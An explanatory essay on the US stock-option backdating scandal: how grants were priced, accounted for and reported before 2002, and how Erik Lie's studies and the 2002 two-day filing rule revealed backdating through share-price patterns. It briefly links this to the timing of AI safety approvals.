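# The stock-option backdating scandal, its statistical detection, and lessons for AI safety approvals

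## How stock options were granted, priced and reported before 2002

Stock-option backdating means recording an option award as made on an earlier date than it actually was, usually a date when the share price was low. Many US companies did this in the late 1990s and early 2000s without telling their shareholders, and in 2006 it became a national scandal. By March 2007 about 200 companies were under federal investigation or had restated their earnings, according to *Stock Options* (Bickley and Shorter, 2007), a report that two economists wrote for the US Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, and the Department of Justice took the position that hiding the practice and misstating the accounts amounted to financial fraud, according to *On the Use (and Abuse) of Stock Option Grants* (Heron, Lie and Perry, 2007).

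Much of the early evidence came from finance researchers who had no access to board documents. They compared the official dates of option awards with the surrounding share prices, and the dates looked too favorable to recipients to be chance. The same doubt can arise about other records whose value depends on being made on time, including the safety approvals that AI developers sign before releasing a model.

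Backdating paid because of the rules on pricing, accounting, tax and reporting that applied before 2002.

### What an option is, and who granted it

A stock option is a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now, called the exercise price. Recipients usually had ten years to use the option, and they had to wait at least a year before they could begin (Maremont and Forelle, *Bosses' Pay*, The Wall Street Journal, 2006). An option is "at the money" if its exercise price equals the market price on the day of the award, and "in the money" if its exercise price is lower. The gap between the two prices is the option's intrinsic value. An at-the-money option has no intrinsic value on its first day, but it is still worth having because the share price may rise and the holder loses nothing if it falls.

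The board of directors decided on grants to executives, normally through its compensation committee, a group of directors who set senior pay. Some boards approved awards orally and completed the documents later, according to the SEC accounting staff's *Letter from Chief Accountant to Lawrence Salva* (2006). Some committees approved a total number of options and left managers to divide it among employees. In other cases, a manager chose the awards for subordinates and collected the formal approvals afterwards. Executives therefore often helped decide the awards.

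Companies also had a lot of freedom over when to grant options. Lie (2006), in *Testimony of Erik Lie*, told a Senate committee that yearly awards were common but most companies followed no fixed calendar. A scheduled grant, which falls on about the same date each year, leaves little room to choose the day. Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, had a sample of about 40,000 grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005. In half of them, the exercise price matched the closing share price on the grant date, the official date of the award. In another 12 percent, it matched the previous day's close. That already gave companies a small advantage, because they could make a grant on a day when the share price had jumped and use the previous day's lower price.

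Suppose, then, that a compensation committee meets on April 15 and awards its chief executive 100,000 options. The share stands at $30, so an at-the-money grant has an exercise price of $30. A month earlier, on March 15, the share had dipped to $20. If the committee writes March 15 on the papers, the exercise price becomes $20, and the options have an intrinsic value from the first day of

100,000 × ($30 − $20) = $1,000,000.

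If the share price has reached $50 when the chief executive uses the options, he makes $3 million instead of the $2 million he would have made from an honest grant. If it has fallen to $25, he makes $500,000 instead of nothing. The extra money comes from the other shareholders, since the company sells him its shares for $10 less apiece. Companies often limited the number of options an executive could receive, as Heron and his co-authors point out, and a lower exercise price was a way to make the same number worth more.

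### Why companies did not offer the lower price openly

The committee could legally have granted options at $20 on April 15 and disclosed it. But this would have reduced the company's reported earnings, increased its taxes, and probably broken a promise to shareholders.

Opinion No. 25 of the Accounting Principles Board, or APB 25, governed the accounting for option grants from 1972 until a new standard replaced it in 2005 and 2006. Under APB 25, a company recorded as an expense the option's intrinsic value on the "measurement date", the first date on which both the number of shares due to the employee and the price were known. At-the-money options had no intrinsic value on that date, so a company could grant any number of them without recording an expense. In 1999 the retailer Abercrombie & Fitch gave its chief executive 4.66 million options. Maremont and Forelle cite an estimate that the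 grant was worth $120 million, in a year when the firm's net income was $150 million, and the company did not have to deduct any of it from profits. Accounting rule makers had tried to end this treatment in the early 1990s, but companies fought the plan and Congress sided with them in 1994. The rule makers settled for a footnote showing what the expense would have been.

Using the false date as the measurement date reduced the reported cost of a grant. The example grant costs $1 million when measured on April 15, the day the committee actually decided, but nothing when measured on March 15.

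Tax law pushed the same way. In 1993 Congress added section 162(m) to the tax code, which stopped a public company from deducting more than $1 million a year in pay for its chief executive or any of its four other best-paid officers. Pay for performance was exempt. The tax regulation, the Internal Revenue Service's *Certain employee remuneration in excess of $1,000,000*, treated a stock option as performance pay if the compensation committee made the grant, the plan stated a maximum number of shares per employee, and the recipient could gain only from a rise in the share price after the grant date. An option with an exercise price below the market price on that date failed the last condition, and then "none of the compensation" from it qualified. APB 25 charged a company in proportion to the discount. Section 162(m) took away the whole exemption for a discount of a single dollar. (The 2017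 tax act has since abolished the exemption for performance pay, according to the IRS.)

The table shows the calculation for the 100,000 options, assuming that the chief executive's salary already uses up the $1 million allowance and that he exercises when the share price is $50.

| Grant decided on April 15 | Exercise price | Expense under APB 25 | Company's tax deduction at exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
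| At the money | $30 | none | $2 million |
| In the money, openly | $20 | $1 million | none |
| Backdated to March 15 and treated as at the money | $20 | none | $3 million |

In the last row, the company claims a larger tax deduction than an honest grant would have given it, an irony that Heron and his co-authors also note. Congress had meant section 162(m) to restrain executive pay, but the average value of option grants to chief executives of S&P 500 companies rose 45 percent in 1994, the law's first year, according to figures that Maremont and Forelle quote.

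Incentive stock options, a smaller class, gave employees a separate tax advantage, and companies could not grant them in the money. They mattered less for executives because they were capped at $100,000 per employee per year.

Companies granted options under written plans, which commonly promised shareholders that the exercise price would be no lower than the fair market value on the grant date. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Stock Options Backdating* (2009), the printed record of a September 2006 hearing, Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, recalled that the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ did not require a shareholder vote on such plans until 2003. But a company that wanted the tax exemption under section 162(m) already needed shareholder approval. Where a plan allowed only at-the-money grants, a committee that openly chose $20 on April 15 may have had no authority to make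 the award. The honest course was to ask shareholders for permission, but executives may have been reluctant to do so, because an option that is $10 in the money on its first day rewards them for a rise that has already happened.

### What outsiders saw, and when

Officers and directors of public companies must report their dealings in the company's shares and options to the SEC. Under the timetable that the SEC replaced in 2002, they reported most transactions on Form 4, due within ten days after the end of the month in which the transaction took place. If an option grant met certain conditions, they could report it instead on Form 5, a yearly form due within 45 days after the end of the company's fiscal year (Federal Register, 2002).

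If a company's fiscal year ended on December 31, a grant dated March 15 had to be reported on Form 4 by April 10 or on Form 5 by February 14 of the next year. A grant dated January 5 could therefore go undisclosed for more than thirteen months. Shareholders also received a proxy statement before each annual meeting, with a summary table of executive pay. In those years the table had to show the number of options but not their estimated value, so it would have listed "100,000" whether the exercise price was $20 or $30.

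Both deadlines ran from the official grant date, and the form gave no independent evidence of when the decision had been made. The committee that met on April 15 and dated the grant March 15 had missed the Form 4 deadline by five days, but it still had ten months to file Form 5. It could also have waited until December and picked the date with the lowest share price of the year. Bickley and Shorter describe an invented company that awards options on December 31, 1998, when the share price is $50, and dates them August 15, when the price was at its low for the year, $30. The recipient's Form 5 would have been on time. From August 29, 2002, grants had to be reported within two business days, which removed most of the time available for backdating.

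The reporting lag is the time between the official grant date and the filing. The filing date was public, but nobody outside the company could have checked the grant date directly. A long lag does not by itself prove backdating, since the rules allowed it, but the lag is the most a company could have backdated the grant while still appearing to comply.

### Other ways to get a low price

Several other things can look like backdating. Suppose the share price in the earlier example falls from $30 in early March to $20 by March 15 after a poor sales report, then recovers to $30 by April 15 on news of a large contract. The public record shows 100,000 options dated March 15 at $20. At least four different sequences of events could explain that record.

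- *Backdating*: the committee decided on April 15 and wrote down March 15.
- *Spring-loading*: the committee really did meet on March 15, and its members already knew about the contract that the company would announce in April.
- *Bullet-dodging*: the committee planned to meet in early March, learned that the sales report would be bad, and put the grant off until the price had dropped.
- *An ordinary grant after a price fall*: the committee met on March 15, knew nothing that the market did not, and thought the share was cheap. It might have been wrong.

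Insiders can also time the news instead of the grant. Lie gives the example of a company that plans to announce a share buyback, which usually raises the share price, and delays the announcement until after a known grant date. This works even with scheduled grants.

Only backdating uses a false grant date. The SEC's accounting staff therefore treated spring-loading and bullet-dodging differently. They used the market price on the real date without adjusting for what insiders knew, so an at-the-money grant still produced no compensation expense under APB 25. Lawyers disagreed about whether spring-loading was legal. Some argued that it deceived no one involved in the grant, because the board knew the same secrets as the executive who received the options. Others replied that the shareholders paid for the options and did not know those secrets. The second view seems closer to how an ordinary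 owner would see it, though the analogy with insider trading is awkward when the company itself is the other party.

Prices alone will rarely show which of the four took place in a single grant, but over many grants the four should leave different patterns. When an ordinary grant follows a price fall, the price has no particular tendency afterwards. Bullet-dodging produces much the same pattern, because the bad news is already out. Spring-loading produces a rise after the grant date but needs no fall before it. Backdating with hindsight tends to produce both a fall before the date and a rise after it, because the person choosing the date already knows how the price moved.

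### When backdating could be lawful

In 2006 and 2007, defenders of the companies often said that backdating was legal if a company accounted for it correctly. There is some truth in this. Bickley and Shorter write that the practice "is not necessarily illegal", and *Backdating Stock Options*, a client alert from the law firm Stoel Rives, listed the conditions under which most ways of granting options would be safe. The company had to avoid forging documents, obtain proper approval, disclose what it had done, handle the accounting and tax correctly, and follow the terms of its plan.

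Few cases could have met all the conditions on that list. The legal journalist Parloff (2007), in *On the theory that backdating’s not illegal if you account for it*, argued that people were thinking of in-the-money grants, which were legal, and that the purpose of backdating was to pretend that the grant was something else. A company that told its accountants and shareholders the real date, and had a plan that allowed discounted options, would have gained nothing from writing a false date. Parloff asked readers to name a single company that had backdated options and also disclosed and accounted for them properly. This challenge doesn't prove that no such company existed, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because the benefits in the last row of the table depend on other people believing the date.

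Late paperwork is harder to judge because it can look the same as backdating in the files. A committee may settle every term of an award on March 15 and sign the documents in April. If the delay was short and involved no misrepresentation, the SEC's accounting staff saw no consequence for the accounts. They asked whether the terms and recipients were final on the earlier date. If a company had withdrawn awards or cut the exercise price when its share price fell before the documents were signed, the staff treated all its awards, including those it had left unchanged, as final only once signed. Missing minutes and documents dated only "as of" some day did not settle the question either way. The staff wrote that a run of past grants at or near the lowest price of the surrounding weeks could indicate hindsight.

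### The abnormal return

Spotting such a run across thousands of companies takes a way to separate a share's own movements from those of the market. In a rising market almost any date looks well chosen, because most shares go up afterwards. Researchers therefore use the abnormal return: a share's return minus the return that a model predicts from movements in the wider market. For a share that normally moves one for one with the market:

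The market rises 2 percent in a day, so the model predicts that the share will also rise 2 percent. The share rises 5 percent, so its abnormal return is 5 − 2 = 3 percent.

More generally, the model uses each share's past returns to estimate its average drift, *α*, and its sensitivity to the market, *β*. The abnormal return on a given day is then *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ), where *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's. A technology share with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.5 should rise 3 percent when the market rises 2 percent, so the same 5 percent gain leaves an abnormal return of only 2 percent. The abnormal return can be positive on a day when the share falls, if the model predicted a larger fall.

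Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over a window, often thirty trading days on each side of the grant date, and average the totals across all grants. An event at a single company, such as winning a contract or losing a lawsuit, then has little effect on the average. If grant dates were unrelated to price movements, the average should stay close to zero both before and after the grant.

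## Erik Lie's 2005 study of share prices around grant dates

In practice, the average did not stay close to zero. Before Lie's study, three studies of grants to chief executives had found unusual share-price movements around the grant date, but their findings differed on the pattern.

David Yermack of New York University studied 620 awards that Fortune 500 companies made to their chief executives between 1992 and 1994. The shares did nothing unusual before the awards, but beat the market by more than 2 percent over the next 50 trading days. In *Good Timing*, a 1996 working paper published as a journal article in 1997, Yermack also found that the timing of quarterly earnings announcements fitted this pattern. Chief executives seemed to receive options shortly before good news, a practice known as spring-loading. He considered and rejected insider trading and the manipulation of announcement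 dates as explanations. Investors could not have caused the rise by reacting to the awards either, because the awards stayed secret for many months, as Yermack pointed out in an earlier draft (1995).

David Aboody of UCLA and Ron Kasznik of Stanford tried to rule out the choice of grant date as an explanation. Their 2000 study covered 2,039 awards at 572 firms that granted options on nearly the same date every year. They found no abnormal return before the awards and a rise of almost 2 percent in the 30 days afterwards. Since the dates looked fixed, they concluded that executives were timing the release of news. Buell (1999), in a Stanford article about the research, reported that the firms were more likely to publish bad news before an award and tended to delay good news until after it. Each dollar off the exercise price made an option worth about 68 cents more, or $44,200 on an average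 grant of 65,000 options.

Chauvin and Shenoy (2001), in *Stock price decreases prior to executive stock option grants*, found nearly the reverse. In 783 grants from 1981 to 1992, share prices fell abnormally in the ten days before the grant, with little sign of a rise afterwards. They too thought executives were managing the flow of news. Their data came from reports that companies filed retrospectively after a rule change in 1991, and Lie suspected that this had skewed the sample.

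In all these explanations, executives used what they knew about the company's future. According to CNN Money's *A study in CEO greed* (2006), none of the earlier researchers had suggested that executives were doing anything illegal.

Lie turned to grant timing after failing to show that option grants made executives take more risks, such as borrowing more, according to a newspaper profile, *Options Study Becomes Required Reading*. He then collected a much larger sample than Yermack's, extending to 2002. *Management Science* published the resulting paper, Lie's *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (2004), in May 2005.

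### How Lie dated and sorted the grants

From 1992, proxy statements had to describe each option grant to a top executive during the fiscal year. They did not have to give the grant date, but they did give the date the options expired. Lie assumed that options ran for a whole number of years and counted back from the expiration date to find the grant date. If a proxy statement for the calendar year 1999 lists options that expire on March 15, 2009, the only date in 1999 that fits is March 15.

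Lie took the grants from ExecuComp, a Standard & Poor's database of executive pay at more than 2,000 large companies. It held 11,949 grants to chief executives for the fiscal years 1992 to 2002. He removed grants with missing data and those that only lowered the price of old options or replaced options already used, which left 11,249.

The inferred dates could still be slightly wrong, so Lie checked them against share prices. If the closing price on the inferred date, or on any day up to two days before or after it, equaled the exercise price, he treated that day as the grant date. Otherwise he dropped the grant. This left 5,977 grants, or 53 percent. He could only guess why the rest did not match, but the reasons probably included companies that did not use the closing price and database errors in adjusting for share splits.

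The filter removes nearly half the sample, which is a weakness, but it suits the question. A committee that backdates a grant uses the closing price on the false date, so the filter keeps backdated grants just as it keeps correctly dated ones. It also removes options that were openly in the money, which needed no false date.

Lie then sorted the grants by how much freedom the company seemed to have had over the day:

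- 1,426 were *scheduled*, because they fell within a week of the anniversary of the previous year's award.
- 1,668 were *unscheduled*, because they fell outside that window or because the executive had received no options the year before.
- 2,883 were *unclassified*, because he had no information about the previous year.

The unclassified grants came from companies much like those with unscheduled grants, and their share prices moved similarly, so Lie thought most of these grants were unscheduled too.

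To calculate abnormal returns he used the three-factor model that the finance professors Eugene Fama and Kenneth French published in 1993. It adds two terms to the market model described earlier:

predicted return = *α* + *β* × *MKT* + *s* × *SMB* + *h* × *HML*.

*MKT* is the market's return, *SMB* is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones, and *HML* is the return on companies whose shares are cheap relative to book value minus the return on expensive ones. The model measures the share's return and the market's return in excess of the interest rate on Treasury bills. Lie estimated each share's *α*, *β*, *s* and *h* over the year ending 50 days before the grant, so that price movements around the grant could not influence the prediction.

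### The pattern and its growth

Share prices fell before unscheduled grants and began to recover on the grant date. The average abnormal return was −3 percent over the thirty trading days before the grant, with most of the fall in the last ten. It was 2 percent over the first ten days after the grant and almost another 2 percent over the next twenty. Scheduled grants showed the same pattern much more weakly, with roughly −1 percent before and 1 percent after.

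The pattern also grew stronger with time. Among the unscheduled grants, it was vague in the earliest period, which ended in 1994 and contained only 113 grants, clearer from 1995 to 1998, and very strong from 1999 to 2002. The unclassified grants showed the same trend. This would explain part of the disagreement between the earlier studies, whose samples came mostly from years when the pattern was weaker. Lie also noted that Yermack's exposure of the practice had done little to discourage it.

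To produce this pattern by foresight, executives would have had to forecast their own share prices remarkably well, and to get better at it over time. Lie proposed that some of the grants had been backdated.

Lie had some reason to think that companies could backdate grants. Three pay experts told him they knew of cases in which the grant date came before the decision. One had sat on a large company's compensation committee, which once or twice had to ratify awards that staff had backdated. Lie also searched the news around 100 randomly chosen unscheduled grants and found no public announcement of any of them within a month of the grant date, so outsiders had no chance to object.

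There was documentary evidence too, but only from single companies. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, describe the SEC's June 2003 complaint against Peregrine Systems, a software company. The SEC alleged that Peregrine's option administrator looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings and chose the day with the lowest share price as the grant date. As a result, Peregrine had understated its expenses by about $90 million. At Mercury Interactive, another software company, investigators later identified 49 backdated grants between January 1996 and April 2002. These cases made the hypothesis plausible but could not show whether the practice was common.

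### Why the market's own movements matter

The fall and recovery alone could not show whether grants had been backdated, because a mixture of bullet-dodging and spring-loading would produce much the same pattern in average abnormal returns.

Lie therefore examined the part of the return that the three-factor model predicts from market-wide movements, which the abnormal return excludes. A compensation committee that knows the company will announce a large contract next week can grant options today, but it doesn't know whether the whole market will rise. Over many such grants, the market's movements around the grant date should look ordinary. A committee that meets in April and picks the date with the lowest closing price since January will choose that date whether the price was low because of a poor sales report or because all shares fell that week. Its grant dates will therefore tend to land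 on days when the whole market was low, and the market will appear to have fallen before its grants and risen after them.

The argument has these premises:

1. The market-driven part of the return was unusually low before unscheduled grants and unusually high after them.
2. Executives cannot forecast the whole market over days or weeks.
3. Nothing else makes companies grant options just as the market reaches a low point.

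If all three hold, someone must have chosen at least some of the dates after seeing what the market did.

### Did the market fall before grants and rise after them?

Markets tend to rise, and they do better in some months than in others, so zero is the wrong benchmark for a market-driven return. Lie instead compared each grant date with five random dates for the same company, each one to six months before or after the grant. He then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds that a date is a real grant date rather than a random one change with each return. He included the calendar month because companies make more grants in December, January and February.

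The table gives the coefficients on the market-driven return. A negative coefficient means that grants tended to follow or precede weak markets, and a positive one means strong markets. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no real link. Scheduled grants are split into those within one day of the anniversary and those only within one week of it.

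| Trading days relative to the grant | Unscheduled | Unclassified | Scheduled, within a week | Scheduled, within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 10 days before | −1.09 (0.001) | −0.97 (0.001) | −0.51 (0.397) | −0.87 (0.216) |
| 2 days before | −3.63 (0.002) | −1.09 (0.268) | −5.19 (0.025) | 0.11 (0.967) |
| 2 days after | 3.55 (0.003) | 4.42 (0.000) | 5.73 (0.010) | 4.47 (0.072) |
| 10 to 30 days after | 0.83 (0.008) | 0.80 (0.003) | 0.04 (0.941) | 1.04 (0.110) |

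Unscheduled grants did tend to come after weak markets and before strong ones. The effect on any one date is small, with one extra percentage point of market-driven return in the two days after a date raising the odds that it is a real grant date by about 4 percent. Detecting this takes thousands of grants, and when Lie ran the regression separately for each year, the two-day effect was significant at the 1 percent level in only one year. But it was positive in eight of nine years for unscheduled grants and in all eleven years for unclassified ones.

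The market-driven returns also predict grant dates about as well as the abnormal returns do. For the period from 10 to 30 days after an unscheduled grant, their coefficients are almost identical, at 0.826 and 0.827. The market's coefficient is larger than that of the abnormal return in the two days before the grant and smaller in the two days after. Choosing the date in hindsight should produce roughly this pattern, since a person picking a past low gains the same amount whatever caused it. Under spring-loading, only the company's own price movements would have any predictive power. The estimates are too imprecise to give the comparison much weight, but Lie wrote that his results could not rule out backdating as the source of the entire price pattern.

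Companies may grant options on the same days, in which case a single rise in the market would be counted many times and the p-values would be too small. Lie found 576 unscheduled grants that shared a date with another. When he assigned the grants random dates, an average of 502 did, so he judged the problem minor. His check covers only identical dates. Two grants a week apart also share most of their thirty-day windows, so the p-values for the longer periods are less reliable than those for the two-day ones.

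The scheduled grants serve as a check. Lie's classification allowed a window of two weeks around the anniversary, which is room enough to pick a good day. When he narrowed it to one day either side, the abnormal returns no longer showed the pattern, and none of the coefficients on the market-driven return differed significantly from zero. This counts against Aboody and Kasznik's reading of the price rise, since some of their "fixed" dates may not have been fixed. (Their evidence on the timing of the news itself does not depend on the dates in the same way, and Roddel (2019), in *CEOs profit from issuing negative news releases ahead of stock option grant*, describes later research at the University of Notre Dame with a similar result.)

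The check is less conclusive than Lie's summary suggests. For the grants closest to the anniversary, the coefficient for the two days after the grant is 4.47, larger than the one for unscheduled grants. It falls short of statistical significance because this group contains only about 680 grants. If these dates were fixed, the coefficient should be near zero, but the sample is too small to show whether it is.

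### Could executives have seen the market coming?

Lie raised the possibility that executives could forecast market returns. Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee had reported in 2001 that the market tends to do well over the long term after company insiders buy shares. Heron and Lie cite other insider-trading studies, by Nejat Seyhun and M. P. Narayanan, that also suggest some ability to forecast the market, and they accept that the 2005 results do not rule out this explanation.

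The timing makes it hard to believe that executives were forecasting the market. Someone who correctly senses that shares are cheap this year will buy before a good year, but will be no better than anyone else at picking the right day. In Lie's data, the strongest effects are in the two days on either side of the grant, when the market turned from weak to strong. Lie knew of no evidence that insiders could forecast the market over days or weeks. Executives who could do so would also have been able to use the skill much more profitably than by choosing dates for their options.

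Long-term foresight could still explain some of the gains in the later weeks, so the market-return argument is strongest for the days closest to the grant. The effect of choosing a grant date in hindsight would also be clearest on those days.

### Other reasons for a grant at a market low

A committee's habit of granting options after market drops would explain the weak market before grants without any backdating, but not the strong market afterward. Lie pointed out that executives gain nothing from a market-wide fall unless they foresaw it and delayed the grant, or recognized that the market would recover. They probably lacked the forecasting ability to do either. Without it, granting after a drop would benefit them only if the market usually rebounded within days, and then every trader could profit from the same rule.

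Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues, a group of consultants, made a related objection in *Options Backdating*. Academic studies, they wrote, compare real grants with grants on random days, as if companies chose dates by lottery. An honest company may prefer to grant options when it thinks its shares are undervalued, and prices would then rise after its grants more often than they would by chance. This is a fair criticism of any argument that rests on abnormal returns, since managers may know when their own company is underpriced. It weakens the argument from market-driven returns much less, because managers would have to judge correctly, to within days, when the whole market was underpriced.

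Part of the effect may have a more mundane explanation. For grants priced at the previous day's close, Lie's matching method would have moved the grant date back to that day. If a committee made its award on a day when the market jumped and used the previous day's price, the jump would appear in Lie's data as a rise just after the grant, even though every document was correctly dated. This could inflate the effect in the two days after a grant, but it cannot explain the weak markets before the grant date or the strong ones several weeks later.

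### What the averages cannot reveal

Lie concluded that "at least some" of the official grant dates must have been set retroactively. He could not tell how many, because an average rise of 4 percent after unscheduled grants could mean that every company gained 4 percent, or that one in five gained 20 percent and the rest gained nothing.

Nor could he say which companies were responsible. He wrote that his analysis "might be useless in identifying exactly which firms engage in such activities", and that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to prove backdating in an individual case. One grant at a low price may be luck, and one company rarely made enough grants to chief executives for an average to mean much. (The Wall Street Journal later attempted a different calculation, the odds that a particular executive's run of favorable dates was luck.)

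Lie was also cautious about the law. The option plans he had read required the exercise price to match the market price on the grant date, but they did not forbid a grant date earlier than the decision. This helped companies less than it seemed to, because the accounting rules used the day the terms became final, whatever date the documents carried. By the time he testified to the Senate in 2006, he was describing the forging of documents as a possible federal offense.

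Lie's paper changed how people read the older findings. Olson (2006), testifying at the same hearing for the body that oversees US auditors, said that researchers had largely attributed the favorable dates to companies planning grants ahead of news until Lie's study suggested that the dates were retroactive. But Heron and Lie admitted that it was hard to tell from the 2005 results how much of the price pattern came from backdating and how much from other kinds of timing, even if one accepted that executives could not forecast the market. To separate the two, they needed a change that made backdating harder without affecting the other methods, and the SEC's two-day reporting rule of August 2002 came close to that.

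## The two-day reporting rule of 2002 as a test for backdating

The rule came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 403 required insiders to report dealings in their own company's shares much faster. The SEC's stated aim was to give investors this information sooner. Lie's study of grant dates was published almost three years later.

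### What insiders had to report

Section 403 covers a company's officers and directors and anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a class of its shares. From August 29, 2002, they had two business days to report a transaction. In an example from the SEC's Federal Register notice, Form 4 for a transaction on Tuesday, September 3, had to reach the agency by 5:30 p.m. on Thursday, September 5.

Under the act alone, insiders could still have reported many option grants on the yearly Form 5. The SEC therefore changed its rules from the same day to require them to report grants, and cuts in the exercise price of old options, on Form 4. It allowed extra time only for transactions whose date the insider does not choose, such as a sale that a broker makes under a standing instruction.

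The new deadline applied only to grants dated August 29 or later. A committee that met in October 2002 could in principle still backdate a grant to July and report it on Form 5 the next year. This loophole expired within about a year.

At first insiders could still file on paper. The SEC's *Mandated Electronic Filing and Website Posting for Forms 3, 4 and 5* (2003) required electronic filing from June 30, 2003. The public could then read a form within minutes of the SEC receiving it, and a company with a website had to post the form there by the end of the next business day.

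The two-day deadline still applies, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Section 16 Reporting Rules*. The 2002 rule left out foreign companies, but the SEC's *Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act Disclosure* (2026) extended the reporting requirement to their directors and officers.

### How the deadline separates the explanations

The new deadline, like the old ones, runs from a grant date that the company itself writes on the form. Most companies use the day the committee approves the grant, according to Alan Dye, a specialist on these filings quoted by Heron and Lie.

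The committee in the earlier example meets on April 15 and would like to use the price from March 15. In 2004, April 15 was a Thursday. If the company files that evening, the earliest grant date that meets the deadline is Tuesday, April 13, so the committee has three closing prices to choose from. It can still write March 15, but the form will then show that it was filed four weeks late.

The other explanations don't depend on a delay between the grant and the filing. A committee that knows about a coming contract can grant options on Thursday, April 15, file by Monday, April 19, and see the share price rise when the company announces the contract a week later. An executive who holds back good news until after a fixed grant date can also file on time, as can someone able to forecast the whole market, a possibility that Lie's 2005 results had left open.

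Heron and Lie therefore expected the rule to weaken the price pattern sharply if backdating had caused it. If executives were instead timing grants or news, there was no reason for it to weaken, and it might have kept growing as it had since the early 1990s.

The separation isn't perfect, because quick filing also exposes spring-loading. Under the rule, investors and journalists could see a grant shortly before good news came out, whereas earlier they might not have learned of the grant until months later. Some companies may have stopped spring-loading for that reason, which would look like a fall in backdating in a comparison of the years before and after the rule.

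### Share prices before and after August 2002

For the period after the rule, Heron and Lie took grants to chief executives from a Thomson Financial database of insiders' own filings, so they no longer had to work out grant dates from expiration dates. They started with 6,104 grants made between August 29, 2002 and November 30, 2004, and kept only the 69 percent whose exercise price matched the closing price on the grant date or the day before. They also dropped grants without enough price data and scheduled grants, which they now defined as those made within one day of the anniversary of an earlier grant. This left 3,735 grants.

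Heron and Lie compared the new grants with the last part of Lie's old sample, 1,647 unscheduled grants made between January 1, 2000 and August 28, 2002. The old grants came only from the large companies in ExecuComp, while the new database covered all public companies, so they split the new grants into those at ExecuComp companies and those at smaller ones. They calculated abnormal returns with the same three-factor model as before.

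| Average abnormal return | ExecuComp firms before the rule (1,647 grants) | ExecuComp firms after the rule (1,578 grants) | Smaller firms after the rule (about 2,160 grants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the grant, including the grant date | −5.61% | −1.03% | −1.79% |
| Grant date alone | −0.80% | −0.26% | −0.43% |
| Day after the grant | +1.26% | +0.27% | +0.82% |
| 30 days after the grant | +3.67% | +0.99% | +3.85% |

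At the ExecuComp companies, the fall and the recovery added up to 9.28 percentage points before the rule and 2.02 points after it, a drop of about 78 percent. Both the smaller fall and the smaller recovery were highly significant (p < 0.001).

The pattern also became narrower. Before the rule, the average abnormal return was negative on each of the five days before the grant and positive on each of the five days after it, and nearly all of these averages differed significantly from zero. After the rule, only the averages for the grant date and the next day differed from zero at the 1 percent level. A company filing on time could still use hindsight around those days.

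Grants priced at the previous day's close, a possible source of error in Lie's study, made up 21 percent of the new grants. Heron and Lie found no significant difference in strength between the price pattern around these grants and the pattern around the others. Scheduled grants showed little price pattern in either period.

Heron and Lie concluded that backdating explained "most, if not all" of the pattern before the rule. The figures for larger companies reasonably support "most", but "if not all" needs more support because the comparison cannot show whether the remaining fifth came from two days of hindsight, late filers, or executives who timed grants and news.

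### Quick filers and late filers

A comparison of grants before and after the rule can pick up anything else that changed between the two periods. Heron and Lie's other test used only grants made after the rule and sorted them by reporting lag. According to *The Economic Impact of Backdating of Executive Stock Options* (Narayanan, Schipani and Seyhun, 2007), M. P. Narayanan and Nejat Seyhun, finance professors at the University of Michigan, were the first to propose a test of this kind. A longer lag leaves more past prices to choose from, so if backdating causes the price pattern, the pattern should grow with the lag. If executives are instead granting options before good news, the lag should make no difference.

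The SEC received reports of half of the 3,735 grants two trading days after the grant date, and of only 17 percent earlier. The table gives the abnormal returns by lag, with p-values in brackets.

| Filed | Grants | 30 days before the grant, including the grant date | 30 days after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one trading day | 670 | −0.35% (0.650) | +0.27% (0.724) |
| Two trading days later | 1,857 | −1.18% (0.020) | +1.85% (0.000) |
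| Three trading days later | 546 | −1.81% (0.031) | +2.57% (0.001) |
| More than three trading days later | 663 | −3.14% (0.000) | +7.31% (0.000) |

Twenty-one percent of the filings missed the deadline. Most filings in the three-day row met it, because Heron and Lie had moved their grant dates back by a day to match the exercise price.

The pattern grows with each increase in the reporting delay. Among the filings with the longest delays, the stock's rise after the grant was twice the average rise at ExecuComp companies before the rule. The average lag in this group must have been well over a month, because the average across the whole sample was about ten days even though two-thirds of the forms arrived within two.

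Heron and Lie wrote that the pattern had "completely vanished" among the quickest filers, but their data are too imprecise to rule out a modest amount of spring-loading. The p-value for the 30 days after these grants implies a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The 0.28 percent rise on the day after the grant only just missed significance at the 5 percent level. It could be due to chance or to companies using the one day of hindsight they had left.

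In the latest group, the significant falls and rises came two or more days away from the grant date, and the move on the grant date itself was not significant. This is odd, because picking the lowest closing price out of several weeks should put the sharpest turn right at the grant date. Some companies may have chosen a date near the low instead, but Heron and Lie did not examine this.

### What happened after the filing

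Once a company has filed, it can no longer use later prices to choose the grant date. Backdating therefore cannot explain a rise in the share price after the filing. With a spring-loaded grant, however, the price should often keep rising after the filing, because the company may not have announced its good news yet.

Heron and Lie measured average abnormal returns on the filing day and each of the next three days for each of the four lag groups. One of the 16 averages was significant at the 1 percent level, an abnormal return of 0.26 percent on the day after the filing for grants reported two days after the grant date. They suggested that some investors had read the earlier research and bought shares when they saw a new grant. But trading volume was normal that day, and one significant result in 16 may well be due to chance.

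This test is evidence against spring-loading as a major cause, but it covers only a few days, so it would not detect a company that granted options a month before good news.

### Narayanan and Seyhun's larger samples

Narayanan and Seyhun studied far more grants, because they included executives below the top job. Their first sample had over 600,000 grants from 1992 to 2002, nearly all from before the rule, when a long lag was usually legal. The average lag was 170 days. They counted how often a fall in the ten days before the grant came with a rise in the ten days after it, in both cases measured by abnormal returns. Heron and Lie report the results:

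- with a lag of 25 days or less, 28 percent of grants showed this reversal;
- with a lag of 26 to 125 days, 32 percent did;
- with a lag of more than 125 days, 34 percent did.

If rises and falls were equally likely and unrelated, about 25 percent of grants would show a reversal by chance. The differences between the groups are small but in the direction expected from backdating.

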